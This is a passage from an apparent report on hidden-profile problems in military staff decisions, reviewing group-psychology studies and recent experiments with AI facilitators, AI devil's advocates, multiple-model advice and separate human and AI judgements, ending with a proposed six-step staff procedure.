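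A commander can seldom truthfully say that one course of action is provably best, but he can break the choice into smaller questions that have answers. For example, the staff can establish whether the bridge will carry its heaviest vehicle, even though no one can prove that the southern route is better. These smaller questions might have the same effect as the belief in the mystery experiment, but that is conjecture.

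### Facts first

Asking members to collect the facts before they state a preference should prevent early agreement, but the experiments described earlier gave mixed results. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) helps explain why. In the three studies it reviews, groups that followed the instruction exchanged more facts, both shared and unique. Decisions improved in the 1998 study of physicians by Larson and colleagues but not in a 1997 study by Mennecke. The third study did not analyse decisions.

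In a 1995 study by Stewart and Stasser, cited in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, groups' written summaries of their discussions were more likely to include facts that were widely known beforehand than facts only one member had known. A staff that relies on one officer's minutes could therefore lose a point about fuel that only one member of the staff knew, even after it has come up in discussion. It would be safer for each officer to write down his own facts before the meeting and check the minutes against them.

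Training can also teach members about the biases. In 1994, Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys asked groups to plan how they would reach the decision and warned them about three common mistakes, such as adopting the first solution anyone discussed. They then showed a four-minute video of a group doing it well. Trained groups discussed more facts, but the task had no single best answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the decisions were better.

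Klocke suspected that people need to experience a bias before they will guard against it, so he added a group exercise and a real-life example to his own training. One version of the training explained the bias towards shared facts, and the other explained the bias towards members' first preferences. Groups given either version discussed more facts and favoured their first preferences less, but their decisions did not improve.

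Another of his results suggests why. The quality of the groups' decisions correlated with how individual members evaluated and thought about the facts, but not clearly with what the group exchanged. A procedure that only gets members to state facts doesn't stop anyone from discounting them.

Discussion by computer has also had limited success. Members can type at the same time instead of waiting for a turn, so more facts should come out. In 1996 Dennis found that groups did exchange more facts this way but made poor use of them. Dennis also found, as Klocke notes, that members contributed more of their unique facts when these supported their own preference. Greitemeyer and colleagues list three studies in which discussion by computer largely failed to reduce the bias towards shared facts, and one exception, by Lam and Schaubroeck in 2000. A headquarters that moves its meetings to a chat channel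 should not expect better decisions from that alone.

### Going back to the rejected options

Some procedures are used just before the decision, when the facts have been shared but members may still ignore them. One is to have the group rank all the options instead of choosing one. To rank them, members have to discuss even the plans that nobody favours, and they may bring up facts that support those plans.

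According to Klocke, Hollingshead found in 1996 that ranking the options improved decisions in groups that met in person, but not in groups that met online. Greitemeyer and colleagues required all their groups to agree on a ranking of three options, but the groups still failed at nearly every hidden profile. Officers already rank courses of action on each criterion in the Army's decision matrix, so an overall ranking would add little time, but it may also add little benefit.

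An if-then plan requires even less. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2014), in *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, note that people often fail to do what they sincerely intend because habit takes over, they miss the right moment, or they have too much else on their minds. An if-then plan ties the intention to a definite moment, which helps in other settings. In one experiment they describe, people had to leave their usual route to the cafeteria to collect a voucher. About half of those without an if-then plan remembered, compared with 80 percent of those with one.

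A staff officer's version might be: "When the chair asks for our final recommendation, I will first go over the advantages of the plans I did not choose." In both experiments by Thürmer and colleagues, all participants aimed to find the best option, earned money for correct decisions, and learned that they should review the advantages of the options they had not preferred. Only half linked this review to the moment before deciding. They identified the best option significantly more often than the others, who rarely did.

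The first experiment replaced real discussion with a scripted, computer-animated one, so everyone received the same facts. The benefit must therefore have come from how participants used the facts, which is where Klocke's training fell short. An if-then plan that works this way cannot recover a fact that nobody has mentioned, so it would probably work best alongside something that increases disclosure, such as naming experts. The second experiment used real groups, and Wieber, Thuermer and Gollwitzer (2012) had already reported benefits for groups with hidden profiles and other tasks. But all of this evidence comes from the same three researchers, so independent replication would make it more convincing.

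### Norms, accountability and leadership

A group's norms can influence how its members value a new fact. *Quality of decision making and group norms* (Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, 2001) reports two studies in which a norm of critical thought improved groups' decisions and a norm of consensus did not. According to Klocke, the researchers created the critical norm by having members first discuss a policy proposal that almost all of them disliked. Members presumably carried the habit of finding fault into the next task.

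The effect seems to have come from how members valued the facts, since groups with the consensus norm valued shared information more than critical groups did. A staff could try the same warm-up by spending ten minutes criticizing an old plan that everyone considers bad. It is unclear whether the staff would stay critical once the commander arrived. Klocke also lists a 2004 study by Galinsky and Kray in which groups made better decisions after being prompted to think about how events might have turned out differently.

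Accountability can make groups focus more or less on unique facts, depending on what members expect to explain. In the 1998 experiment described earlier, groups whose members expected to discuss their decision with a panel focused less on unique facts. Someone who must defend a choice benefits from collecting reasons for it, and the safest reasons are the ones everybody accepts. Under process accountability, officers would instead explain how they searched for and weighed information. An officer who expects the commander to ask "What did each section know that the others didn't?" benefits from finding out before the briefing. The 1998 result does not count against process accountability, because the panel asked about the decision.

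Earlier sections described how participative leaders, who encourage members to speak, drew more facts out of their groups, both shared and unique. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that participative leadership led to better decisions when the leader's own information favoured a worse option. A commander who already held the decisive facts might lose little by directing the discussion firmly, but in a hidden profile he does not hold them, and he can't know beforehand whether he is facing one.

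### When members really disagree

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help their student groups, but it did not. Twenty years later, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the idea again with a better design. Groups of three acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each member read only six points about each candidate. These made the best candidate look worst, with three good points and three bad, while each rival had four good and two bad.

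The members had 25 minutes to study the material, then privately noted a preference and handed the material back. The researchers formed the groups only after this, matching people by the candidates they preferred. This let them vary disagreement while keeping the division of facts the same, and create groups whose members disagreed although all of them were wrong. All 19 groups that had received the full information chose the best candidate.

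| Members' first preferences | Unique facts mentioned | Length of discussion | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 42% | 15 minutes | 7% |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, the third another | 57% | 24 minutes | 28% |
| Each prefers a different wrong candidate | 59% | 27 minutes | 25% |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, the third the best one | 56% | 23 minutes | 65% |
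| Each prefers a different candidate, one of them the best | 63% | 28 minutes | 59% |

Groups whose members agreed from the start had as much time as the others but saw little reason to use it. One group exchanged preferences and decided without mentioning any facts. Four groups never mentioned a fact about the candidate they should have chosen. Groups whose members disagreed introduced more facts and returned to each one more than twice as often. Shared facts still came up more than unique ones, but these groups repeated the two kinds more evenly.

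In the two-route example, assuming all the shared facts come up, if the chance of mentioning each unique fact rose from 42 to 58 percent, South's chance of leading would rise from 20 to 44 percent.

When one member of a divided group preferred the best candidate, that member kept him under discussion. These groups mentioned 77 percent of the facts about him, compared with 58 percent in divided groups without such a supporter, although they did not mention many more unique facts. They chose the best candidate 62 percent of the time, because the discussion supplied evidence for him that the supporter lacked. If they had followed their majority, or chosen each candidate in proportion to his support, they would have succeeded at most a third of the time.

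The benefit of disagreement is less certain when every member is wrong. Of the 46 groups that disagreed, 12 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 28 that agreed. The researchers' test gives a 4.4 percent probability of so large a gap arising by chance, just under the usual limit of 5 percent, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives about 6.5 percent. The advantage of having one member who is right is much larger and does not depend on the choice of test. But the researchers could not assign correct preferences at random, and people who saw through misleading facts on their own may have been more capable or more persuasive.

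An earlier study, *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001), found a similar result. Half of the groups whose three members each preferred a different candidate chose correctly, compared with none of the groups whose members agreed. However, there were only three candidates, so one member of each fully divided group already preferred the right one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also report a likely reason why Stasser and Titus found no effect. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by dividing the facts differently, but members' actual preferences matched the plan in at most about a quarter of the groups.

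When a staff has only two courses of action, such as a northern and a southern route, anyone who rejects one wants the other. The dissenter in a hidden profile is therefore always right, so officers cannot disagree without one of them favouring the best course. With three or more courses of action they can, and their disagreement can still be useful.

A commander cannot easily arrange for a meeting to include people who disagree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that using disagreement as a remedy requires knowing people's preferences in advance and being free to choose who attends, and that it lengthens meetings and can weaken a group's cohesion. A chair could ask officers to send him their preferences privately, and invite someone from outside the staff when they all agree. He should keep the answers to himself, because officers who learn that they are in the majority tend to judge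 new facts less fairly. If he announced only the disagreements, the officers would soon work out that his silence meant they agreed. He also should not treat agreement as a sign of error, because in a manifest profile everybody agrees on the right plan.

### Assigning someone to disagree

If a staff has no real dissenter, the chair can appoint one. Older studies found that such techniques improve decisions, but Greitemeyer and colleagues note that the members of those groups all received the same information. The techniques may just have helped members think harder about facts they already had. The researchers tested whether such techniques also bring out facts that only one member holds by having group members argue for every option in turn.

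In half of the 28 groups, members switched options every three minutes. This rotation gave everyone a chance to mention every fact, and the group then had four minutes to decide. Over four tasks, these groups mentioned 44 percent of their unique facts and 76 percent of their shared facts, compared with 38 percent and 69 percent in groups that talked freely.

Decisions did not improve significantly. In most cases all three members had started with the same wrong favourite, and when a majority preferred an option at the start, the group chose it 91 percent of the time. No group chose the right option unless at least one member had preferred it from the beginning.

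A larger experiment might have detected a small benefit. With 14 groups of each kind, the researchers had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In the two-route example, a rise in disclosure from 38 to 44 percent would raise South's chance of leading only from 16 to 23 percent, even if every officer weighed the facts fairly. The procedure did no apparent harm. In the fourth task, a manifest profile, 89 percent of all the groups chose correctly.

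The evidence for using a single devil's advocate is more favourable but more limited. In *Devil's Advocates*, Roberto (2012) describes an experiment he ran with Waddell and Yoon using the murder mystery from Stasser's research. In some groups, they asked one member to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage different ways of thinking. These groups did much better than groups without an advocate. The researchers did not observe what the advocates did, so it is unclear whether the advocates drew out unique clues or made the group use them better. Based on other research, Roberto believes that advocates help more by getting people to explore new options than by criticising existing ones.

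One form of assigned dissent may have worked and the other failed because the groups had different tasks. When a group is trying to identify a suspect, a question such as "How do we know he was there?" can bring out the one clue that clears him. When a group is choosing an apartment, members can easily hear about one more advantage and ignore it.

Another difference is that an appointed advocate can go back to the favourite he shares with everyone else when the exercise is over, while a real dissenter still prefers another candidate. The airline experiment required a unanimous decision, so the other members had to convince the dissenter or change their own minds. This explanation is an inference, because neither experiment compared real and assigned dissent directly.

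In Klocke's experiment, members who really disagreed argued more one-sidedly for their own preferences but evaluated the facts they heard with less bias. Their groups made better decisions only if the groups had received no training. An officer who argues stubbornly for the southern route may therefore improve the staff's decision even if his argument is one-sided.

### Effects and costs compared

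The figures in the table compare groups that used a procedure with groups that did not. The times required are rough estimates, except for real disagreement and rotating advocates, where the researchers recorded or set the times. Nearly all the evidence comes from groups of civilians who met only once.

| Procedure | Effect on disclosure | Effect on decisions | Extra time | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
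| Naming who knows more about each option | More unique facts | Better | A minute or two | One direct experiment, with support from related work |
| Saying that a right answer exists | More talk about critical clues | 67% correct, compared with 35% | None | One direct experiment; groups in two others had the same assurance and mostly failed |
| Facts before preferences | More facts of both kinds | Better in one of two studies | Several minutes | Mixed |
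| Training about the biases | More facts of both kinds | No improvement in the one study that could measure it | A training session | Two experiments |
| Discussion by computer | Sometimes more facts | Little benefit | Varies | Several studies, mostly discouraging |
| Ranking all options | Unclear | Better in person, not online | A few minutes | One direct experiment; groups that ranked options elsewhere mostly failed |
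| If-then plan to review rejected options | Not its aim | Better | Under a minute | Two experiments from one team |
| Norm of critical thought | Unclear; less regard for shared facts | Better | A warm-up discussion | Two studies |
| Accountability for the decision | Less focus on unique facts | No improvement | A later interview | One experiment |
| Participative leader | More facts of both kinds | Better if the leader's own facts mislead | Several minutes | One experiment |
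| Rotating advocates | 44% of unique facts, compared with 38% | No significant change | 9 minutes in set roles | One small experiment |
| One devil's advocate | Unclear | Better | A few minutes | One experiment |
| Real disagreement, nobody right at first | 58% of unique facts, compared with 42% | 26% correct, compared with 7% | About 10 minutes | One good experiment, but a borderline result |
| Real disagreement, one member right at first | 60% of unique facts, compared with 42% | 62% correct, compared with 7% | About 11 minutes | One good experiment with a large effect, though not fully random |

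## When and how to bring the AI into the discussion

Groups with a hidden profile did best when one member already preferred the right option, which a commander cannot arrange. An AI could help in other ways, such as identifying who has not spoken or raising an objection that no officer wants to make. The staff has to decide what role to give the AI and when officers should see its output. Researchers have tested several approaches since 2024, mostly on strangers who met once in an online chat.

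### An AI that runs the discussion

A facilitator steers how a group discusses without recommending an option. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each city was described by ten facts, with a good point counting as plus one and a bad point as minus one. The best city scored 6 in total, and the others scored 2 and 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and those facts ranked the same wrong city first for everyone.

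Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. In others, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, acted as facilitator. GPT-4o had none of the facts in advance, but it read the chat and posted a message every 90 seconds. Its instructions were to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons.

| Facilitation | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
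|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 23% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, although they did not send significantly more messages. One likely reason is that GPT-4o often called on silent members by name. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 percent of its groups, compared with 39 percent of the groups without a facilitator. The human facilitators, who were participants with no special training, called on silent members much less often and had no significant effect on the number of facts mentioned.

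The extra facts did not improve decisions, and none of the differences in the last column is significant. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect of GPT-4o runs from 23 percentage points worse than no facilitator to 6 points better, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

Most of the GPT-4o groups mentioned enough facts to put the best city ahead, but fewer than a quarter chose it. Mentioning a point about the wrong favourite was nearly twice as strongly associated with the choice as mentioning a point about the best city. Preference-consistent evaluation would produce this pattern, though the experiment could not identify the cause.

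Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three, who chose among candidates for a professorship. After each message, GPT-5 scored three interventions from 0 to 100 for helpfulness: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, and a challenge to an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote a short message of that kind. In some groups everyone saw the message, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

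Without a facilitator, 32.6 percent of groups voted unanimously for the best candidate. With either kind of facilitator, 56.5 percent did.

It is less clear that better pooling produced the gain. The best candidate, A, had four "exceptional" ratings, and the other two had three each. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that everyone had and two that only he had. The member whose sheet favoured B was missing three of A's exceptional ratings, so he could see that A was ahead only if the others mentioned all three. Córdova and colleagues checked which members had enough information, from their own sheet and the chat, to see that A was ahead.

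| Unanimous votes for A | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members had enough information | 9 of 15 groups | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |
| At least one member did not | 6 of 31 groups | 16 of 34 | 13 of 27 |

Each kind of facilitator produced 11 more successes than no facilitator. Most of these, ten with private facilitators and seven with a shared one, came from groups where at least one member had no counted reason to prefer A. Those members may have trusted a colleague who said that A was exceptional in three areas without naming the areas. They may also have wanted to agree, since everyone earned a bonus only if the whole group chose the best candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with a facilitator.

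### Why one facilitator helped and the other did not

The two experiments differed in almost every feature that could matter.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' own facts | All favoured the same wrong city | Each favoured a different candidate, one of them the best |
| What made an option best | Members' own judgement of good and bad points | The most "exceptional" ratings, as members knew |
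| Payment | Flat fee | Bonus if all chose the best |
| Timing of messages | Every 90 seconds | When a score passed a threshold |
| Challenge to early agreement | No | Yes |
| Success | Majority chose the best | All three chose the best |

The members' starting points are probably the most important difference. In the airline experiment described earlier, groups did far better when one member already preferred the best candidate than when all members preferred the same wrong one. The professorship task was not a full hidden profile in the strict sense, because every group had one member whose sheet favoured A. The facilitator only had to help that member be heard. In the city task, no member had facts that favoured the best city.

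The scoring rule must also have helped, because nobody could argue that an exceptional rating counted for less than it seemed to. Once a summary listed each candidate's ratings, the group had little left to work out. In the city task, by contrast, members had to decide for themselves how much humidity matters at a sporting event.

GPT-5's instructions for the shared version also listed the topics on which each member had private ratings, though not the ratings themselves, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. In a much earlier experiment without AI, telling groups who the experts were had improved decisions.

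The different measures of success may have widened the gap. In the city task, about 90 percent of groups were unanimous anyway. In the professorship task, a facilitator could raise the success rate just by helping members who already leaned towards A to agree.

A staff with a hidden profile resembles the city groups more closely, because all its officers favor the same option at first and nobody has assigned values to their facts. An AI facilitator would probably get more facts into the discussion, but the staff would still need some way to make officers reconsider their first choice. The facilitator could help more if the headquarters told it each section's field, which would be easy to do.

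Participants also found GPT-4o more distracting than the human facilitators. Its messages averaged 79 words, while the humans' averaged nine. Some participants disliked being singled out, and a captain might dislike it more in front of a colonel. Private messages would avoid this, but participants rated private facilitators lower than the shared one, and some complained that each member received different messages.

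### An AI that objects

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested four versions of a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. Their 120 groups, most with three members, predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a private prediction, then saw a separate AI's prediction and discussed the case. The devil's advocate argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and either posted three questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

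Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the AI's prediction throughout made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was probably no more than about seven percentage points. It only just reached significance (p = 0.047), which is weak evidence when comparing four versions. Groups using this version did not follow wrong advice significantly less often.

The devil's advocate also helped least with the defendants the predicting AI most often got wrong. The researchers had deliberately trained the predicting AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences, and it was right about only 37.5 percent of such defendants in the experiment. The devil's advocate may not have directed its questions at this gap because its instructions did not mention it. A headquarters could give an objecting AI a list of the information the recommending system did and did not have.

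The groups with this version were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. Officers might therefore abandon an effective procedure if they judge it by how pleasant the meeting was.

This experiment gave all members the same facts, so it could not test whether objections bring out unique information. In the two-route example, asking "Why not the southern route?" helps only if the engineer then mentions the bridge. With only two courses of action, an AI that always opposes the favourite will argue for the better one in a hidden profile and for the worse one in a manifest profile. Its objection therefore gives the commander no evidence about which situation he is in, and is useful only if it leads an officer to produce a new fact.

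### Objecting through a proxy

An officer may already know the fact but not want to contradict his superior. Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, built a system in which a virtual character named Bob speaks for participants without naming them. The group sits in one room wearing mixed-reality headsets, which show Bob at the table. A participant privately chooses to question, challenge, agree or suggest, then picks a topic and one of three points drafted by a language model. Bob waits for a short pause and makes the point aloud.

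Sixteen students used this system in one discussion and an anonymous text board in another. Eight said they had used Bob to say something they did not say themselves, and three said the same of the board. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Bob spoke 13 times, and four of those times other people took up the point within 20 seconds. None of the six posts on the board led to a comparable exchange. One student made a point through Bob, saw the others respond, and then joined the conversation directly.

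The design works less well for unique facts. The language model drafts its suggestions from the discussion so far, so it is unlikely to bring up a bridge that nobody has mentioned. If only the engineer knows the bridge's load limit, mentioning it reveals him as the source. Hiding his name could even weaken the point, because groups take unique facts more seriously when they come from a known expert.

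A proxy seems better suited to doubts any officer could have, such as whether the AI's information about enemy patrols is out of date. A headquarters could get much of the same benefit without headsets if officers sent their doubts to the chair to read out, although Shen and colleagues did not compare Bob with a person reading the points aloud.

### Several models instead of one

A staff could also ask several AI systems for a recommendation to see whether the systems disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with Japanese online workers who made decisions alone. The workers predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. After giving a first answer, they received advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. These AIs were simple prediction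 programs, each right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons for their predictions.

Advice from three AIs improved accuracy over advice from one by about three or four percentage points in the income and dating tasks, but not significantly in the reoffending task. Five AIs were no better than three. With three AIs, it mattered a great deal whether one disagreed with the other two.

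| Task | Kept a right answer when most AIs were wrong: all agreed / one dissented | Switched to the right answer when most AIs were right: all agreed / one dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but it made people more likely to keep their own answer, right or wrong. When people disagreed with most of the AIs, they were no more accurate if one AI agreed with them. The comparison is imperfect because AIs tend to disagree on harder cases.

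In the two-route example, adding models that all read the common files would probably not produce any disagreement, and their agreement would only put more pressure on the officers. The chair could tell one model to argue for South, but its only evidence would be the width of the road. To get useful disagreement, the staff would have to give the models different information.

### Recording human and AI judgements separately

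Officers who read the AI's recommendation before forming their own view can no longer give an independent opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which one person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides.

The researchers tested this by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos, rather than by recruiting new participants. They compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's answer as advice. Keeping the judgements separate was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

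People who received the AI's answer as advice often stuck to their own first opinion. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time, whereas a fresh second person sided with it 71 percent of the time. But the second person rejected wrong answers only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the people who received the advice.

Overall, the separate procedure was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, it is the better choice if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time. In the ten datasets, the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

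The procedure amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, its accuracy is

pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

If each officer is right 65 percent of the time and the AI is right 75 percent of the time, this gives an accuracy of 76.4 percent, only 1.4 points better than the AI alone. Seven such officers could reach 84.1 percent by weighting their votes correctly against the AI's, but only if they record their votes before they see its recommendation.

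In a hidden profile, however, keeping the verdicts separate would not help. The first officer and the AI both prefer North, so the decision would be final before anyone consulted a second officer, who would also choose North. The officers need to record both their facts and their verdicts separately.

### A sequence for the staff

The table organizes the evidence into a sequence of six steps, which nobody has tested as a whole. "Tested" means an experiment has measured the step or something close to it, though not with a military staff. "Inferred" means the step follows from a model or from experiments on a related question, and "untested" means it has no direct evidence.

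| Step | What the staff does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written estimates | Each section writes down its facts and what they mean for its field before anyone opens the AI output | Tested, but only in small or recombined studies |
| 2. Unique facts by section | The chair circulates one list of facts missing from the common files; officers read it, then privately record a preference | Tested on individuals |
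| 3. What the AI was given | The officer running the AI lists the files it read and their dates | Inferred |
| 4. The recommendation | The chair opens it and compares it with the recorded preferences | Inferred |
| 5. A search for missing facts | Sections identify what the AI lacked, and the officer runs it again with whatever can be added | Untested |
| 6. Recorded objections | Each section writes down its best remaining reason against the favoured course | Untested |

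The first step asks for facts but not for a choice between courses of action, because people tend to defend a preference once they have stated it, as Faulmüller's participants did. Officers may still have a preference, but the form should not make them commit to it. They can record one in step 2, after they have seen what the other sections know.

Natali's small study gives some direct support for waiting to open the AI output until the group has talked, although the groups that talked first also kept more of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Reading the combined list before choosing should reduce these errors, but this is an inference.

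The list of files in step 3 is meant to prevent double counting. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, most people could correct for overlapping sources once their attention was drawn to the overlap. The list could also go out earlier, with the forms for step 1. It would show officers which of their facts were missing from the AI's files without revealing its recommendation.

In step 4, the recorded preferences show how many officers support the recommendation independently. A commander who knew roughly how accurate the AI and the officers were could use the weighting rule described earlier, but he will usually have to estimate both accuracies.

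If running the AI again in step 5 changes the recommendation, the staff knows that the common files were misleading and which new facts mattered. If the recommendation stays the same, the staff at least knows that the AI has now taken the new facts into account. An AI facilitator could help with the search by asking each section about its field. It should run separately from the recommending system and not have access to the recommendation, just as the facilitators in both experiments did not know the best answer.

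Step 6 keeps objections from being lost once the meeting agrees. Officers can sign their objections, or the chair can collect them and read them out. The chair could also have an AI challenge the recommendation at this point, the only form of AI objection that improved accuracy in the 2024 study.

### The two routes, step by step

In step 1, the engineer writes down the southern bridge's load limit, and the logistics officer writes down the new fuel point. The civil affairs officer has to record his telephone call about the empty villages, which he might otherwise have left until evening. The intelligence officer's report about enemy patrols may be too classified for the list. If so, he might be able to say only that he has a point in favour of the southern route, and then brief the commander alone.

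Suppose that writing things down raises the chance of disclosing each unique fact from 0.4 to 0.8 (both values are invented). If the list also includes all the shared facts, South leads in 82 percent of cases before anyone sees the AI's recommendation, up from 18 percent. But if the officers count the recommendation for North as another fact, South leads in only 41 percent of cases and ties in another 41 percent. Nearly two thirds of the benefit of the first two steps therefore depends on the officers recognising that the recommendation adds no new fact.

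The list of files should make this clear, because it contains only what every officer already knew. The staff then adds the fuel point, the bridge and the villages and runs the AI again. Even without the patrol report, South now leads by four points to three. An AI that weighs the points equally would change its recommendation, and the officers could see why.

One officer may still object that the column cannot refuel in the south until morning, which the commander can check before the column leaves. With all eight facts, South leads by 5 to 3, so it would still lead if one southern fact were wrong, but two errors would tie the routes. A second officer could verify the bridge survey while the staff writes the orders.

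### Time pressure and the cost of waiting

The sequence might take half an hour, which is a guess. It is worthwhile only if the decision improves by more than the delay costs. Let a be the chance of choosing the right plan by following the AI immediately, and b the chance after the sequence. Suppose that waiting reduces a right plan's chance of working by a fraction L, and that a wrong plan always fails. The sequence is then worthwhile if

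L < 1 − a/b

The values for three of the cases below come from the earlier model of seven officers. In the fourth, the AI is wrong only in hidden profiles, which make up 7 percent of decisions, and the sequence corrects half of those without introducing errors in any others.

| Situation | Following the AI at once | After the sequence | Largest acceptable loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 75% of the time, independent errors | 75% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
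| AI right 75% of the time, errors linked through common files | 75% | 78.1% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong only in hidden profiles | 93% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| AI right 95% of the time, independent errors | 95% | 95.3% | 0.3% |

With a good AI, then, even a small loss from delay can outweigh the benefit. Many decisions can wait a little, however. Half an hour's delay in the afternoon does no harm if a column cannot leave until dark, but it may be disastrous if the enemy is already approaching the bridge.

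Waiting to consult the AI can also make officers less willing to accept good advice. According to figures from Berger and colleagues, people who formed their own opinion first rejected correct AI advice in about 14 percent of all cases and accepted wrong advice in about 3 percent. For ordinary decisions, a staff may lose more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. When the staff and the AI disagree, a fresh officer who has read the combined list but has not yet stated a preference could help.

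The AI can prepare its recommendation while the officers write, so producing it need not add to the delay. Only the recommendation should be held back. If the system reports that the southern bridge has collapsed, every officer needs that warning at once.

With five minutes left, the chair could read out what the AI was given, ask each officer for one important fact missing from it, and then open the recommendation. In the two-route example, this round would bring out all four unique facts, compared with an average of 1.1 if each officer mentioned a fact at random. This version is also untested, and it could fail if an officer has several unique facts and picks the wrong one.

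If there is no time even for that, the commander can follow a system with a good record on similar decisions and ask the sections afterwards what information it lacked. Over many decisions, the headquarters could use their answers to make its own estimate of how often its shared files point to the wrong plan.
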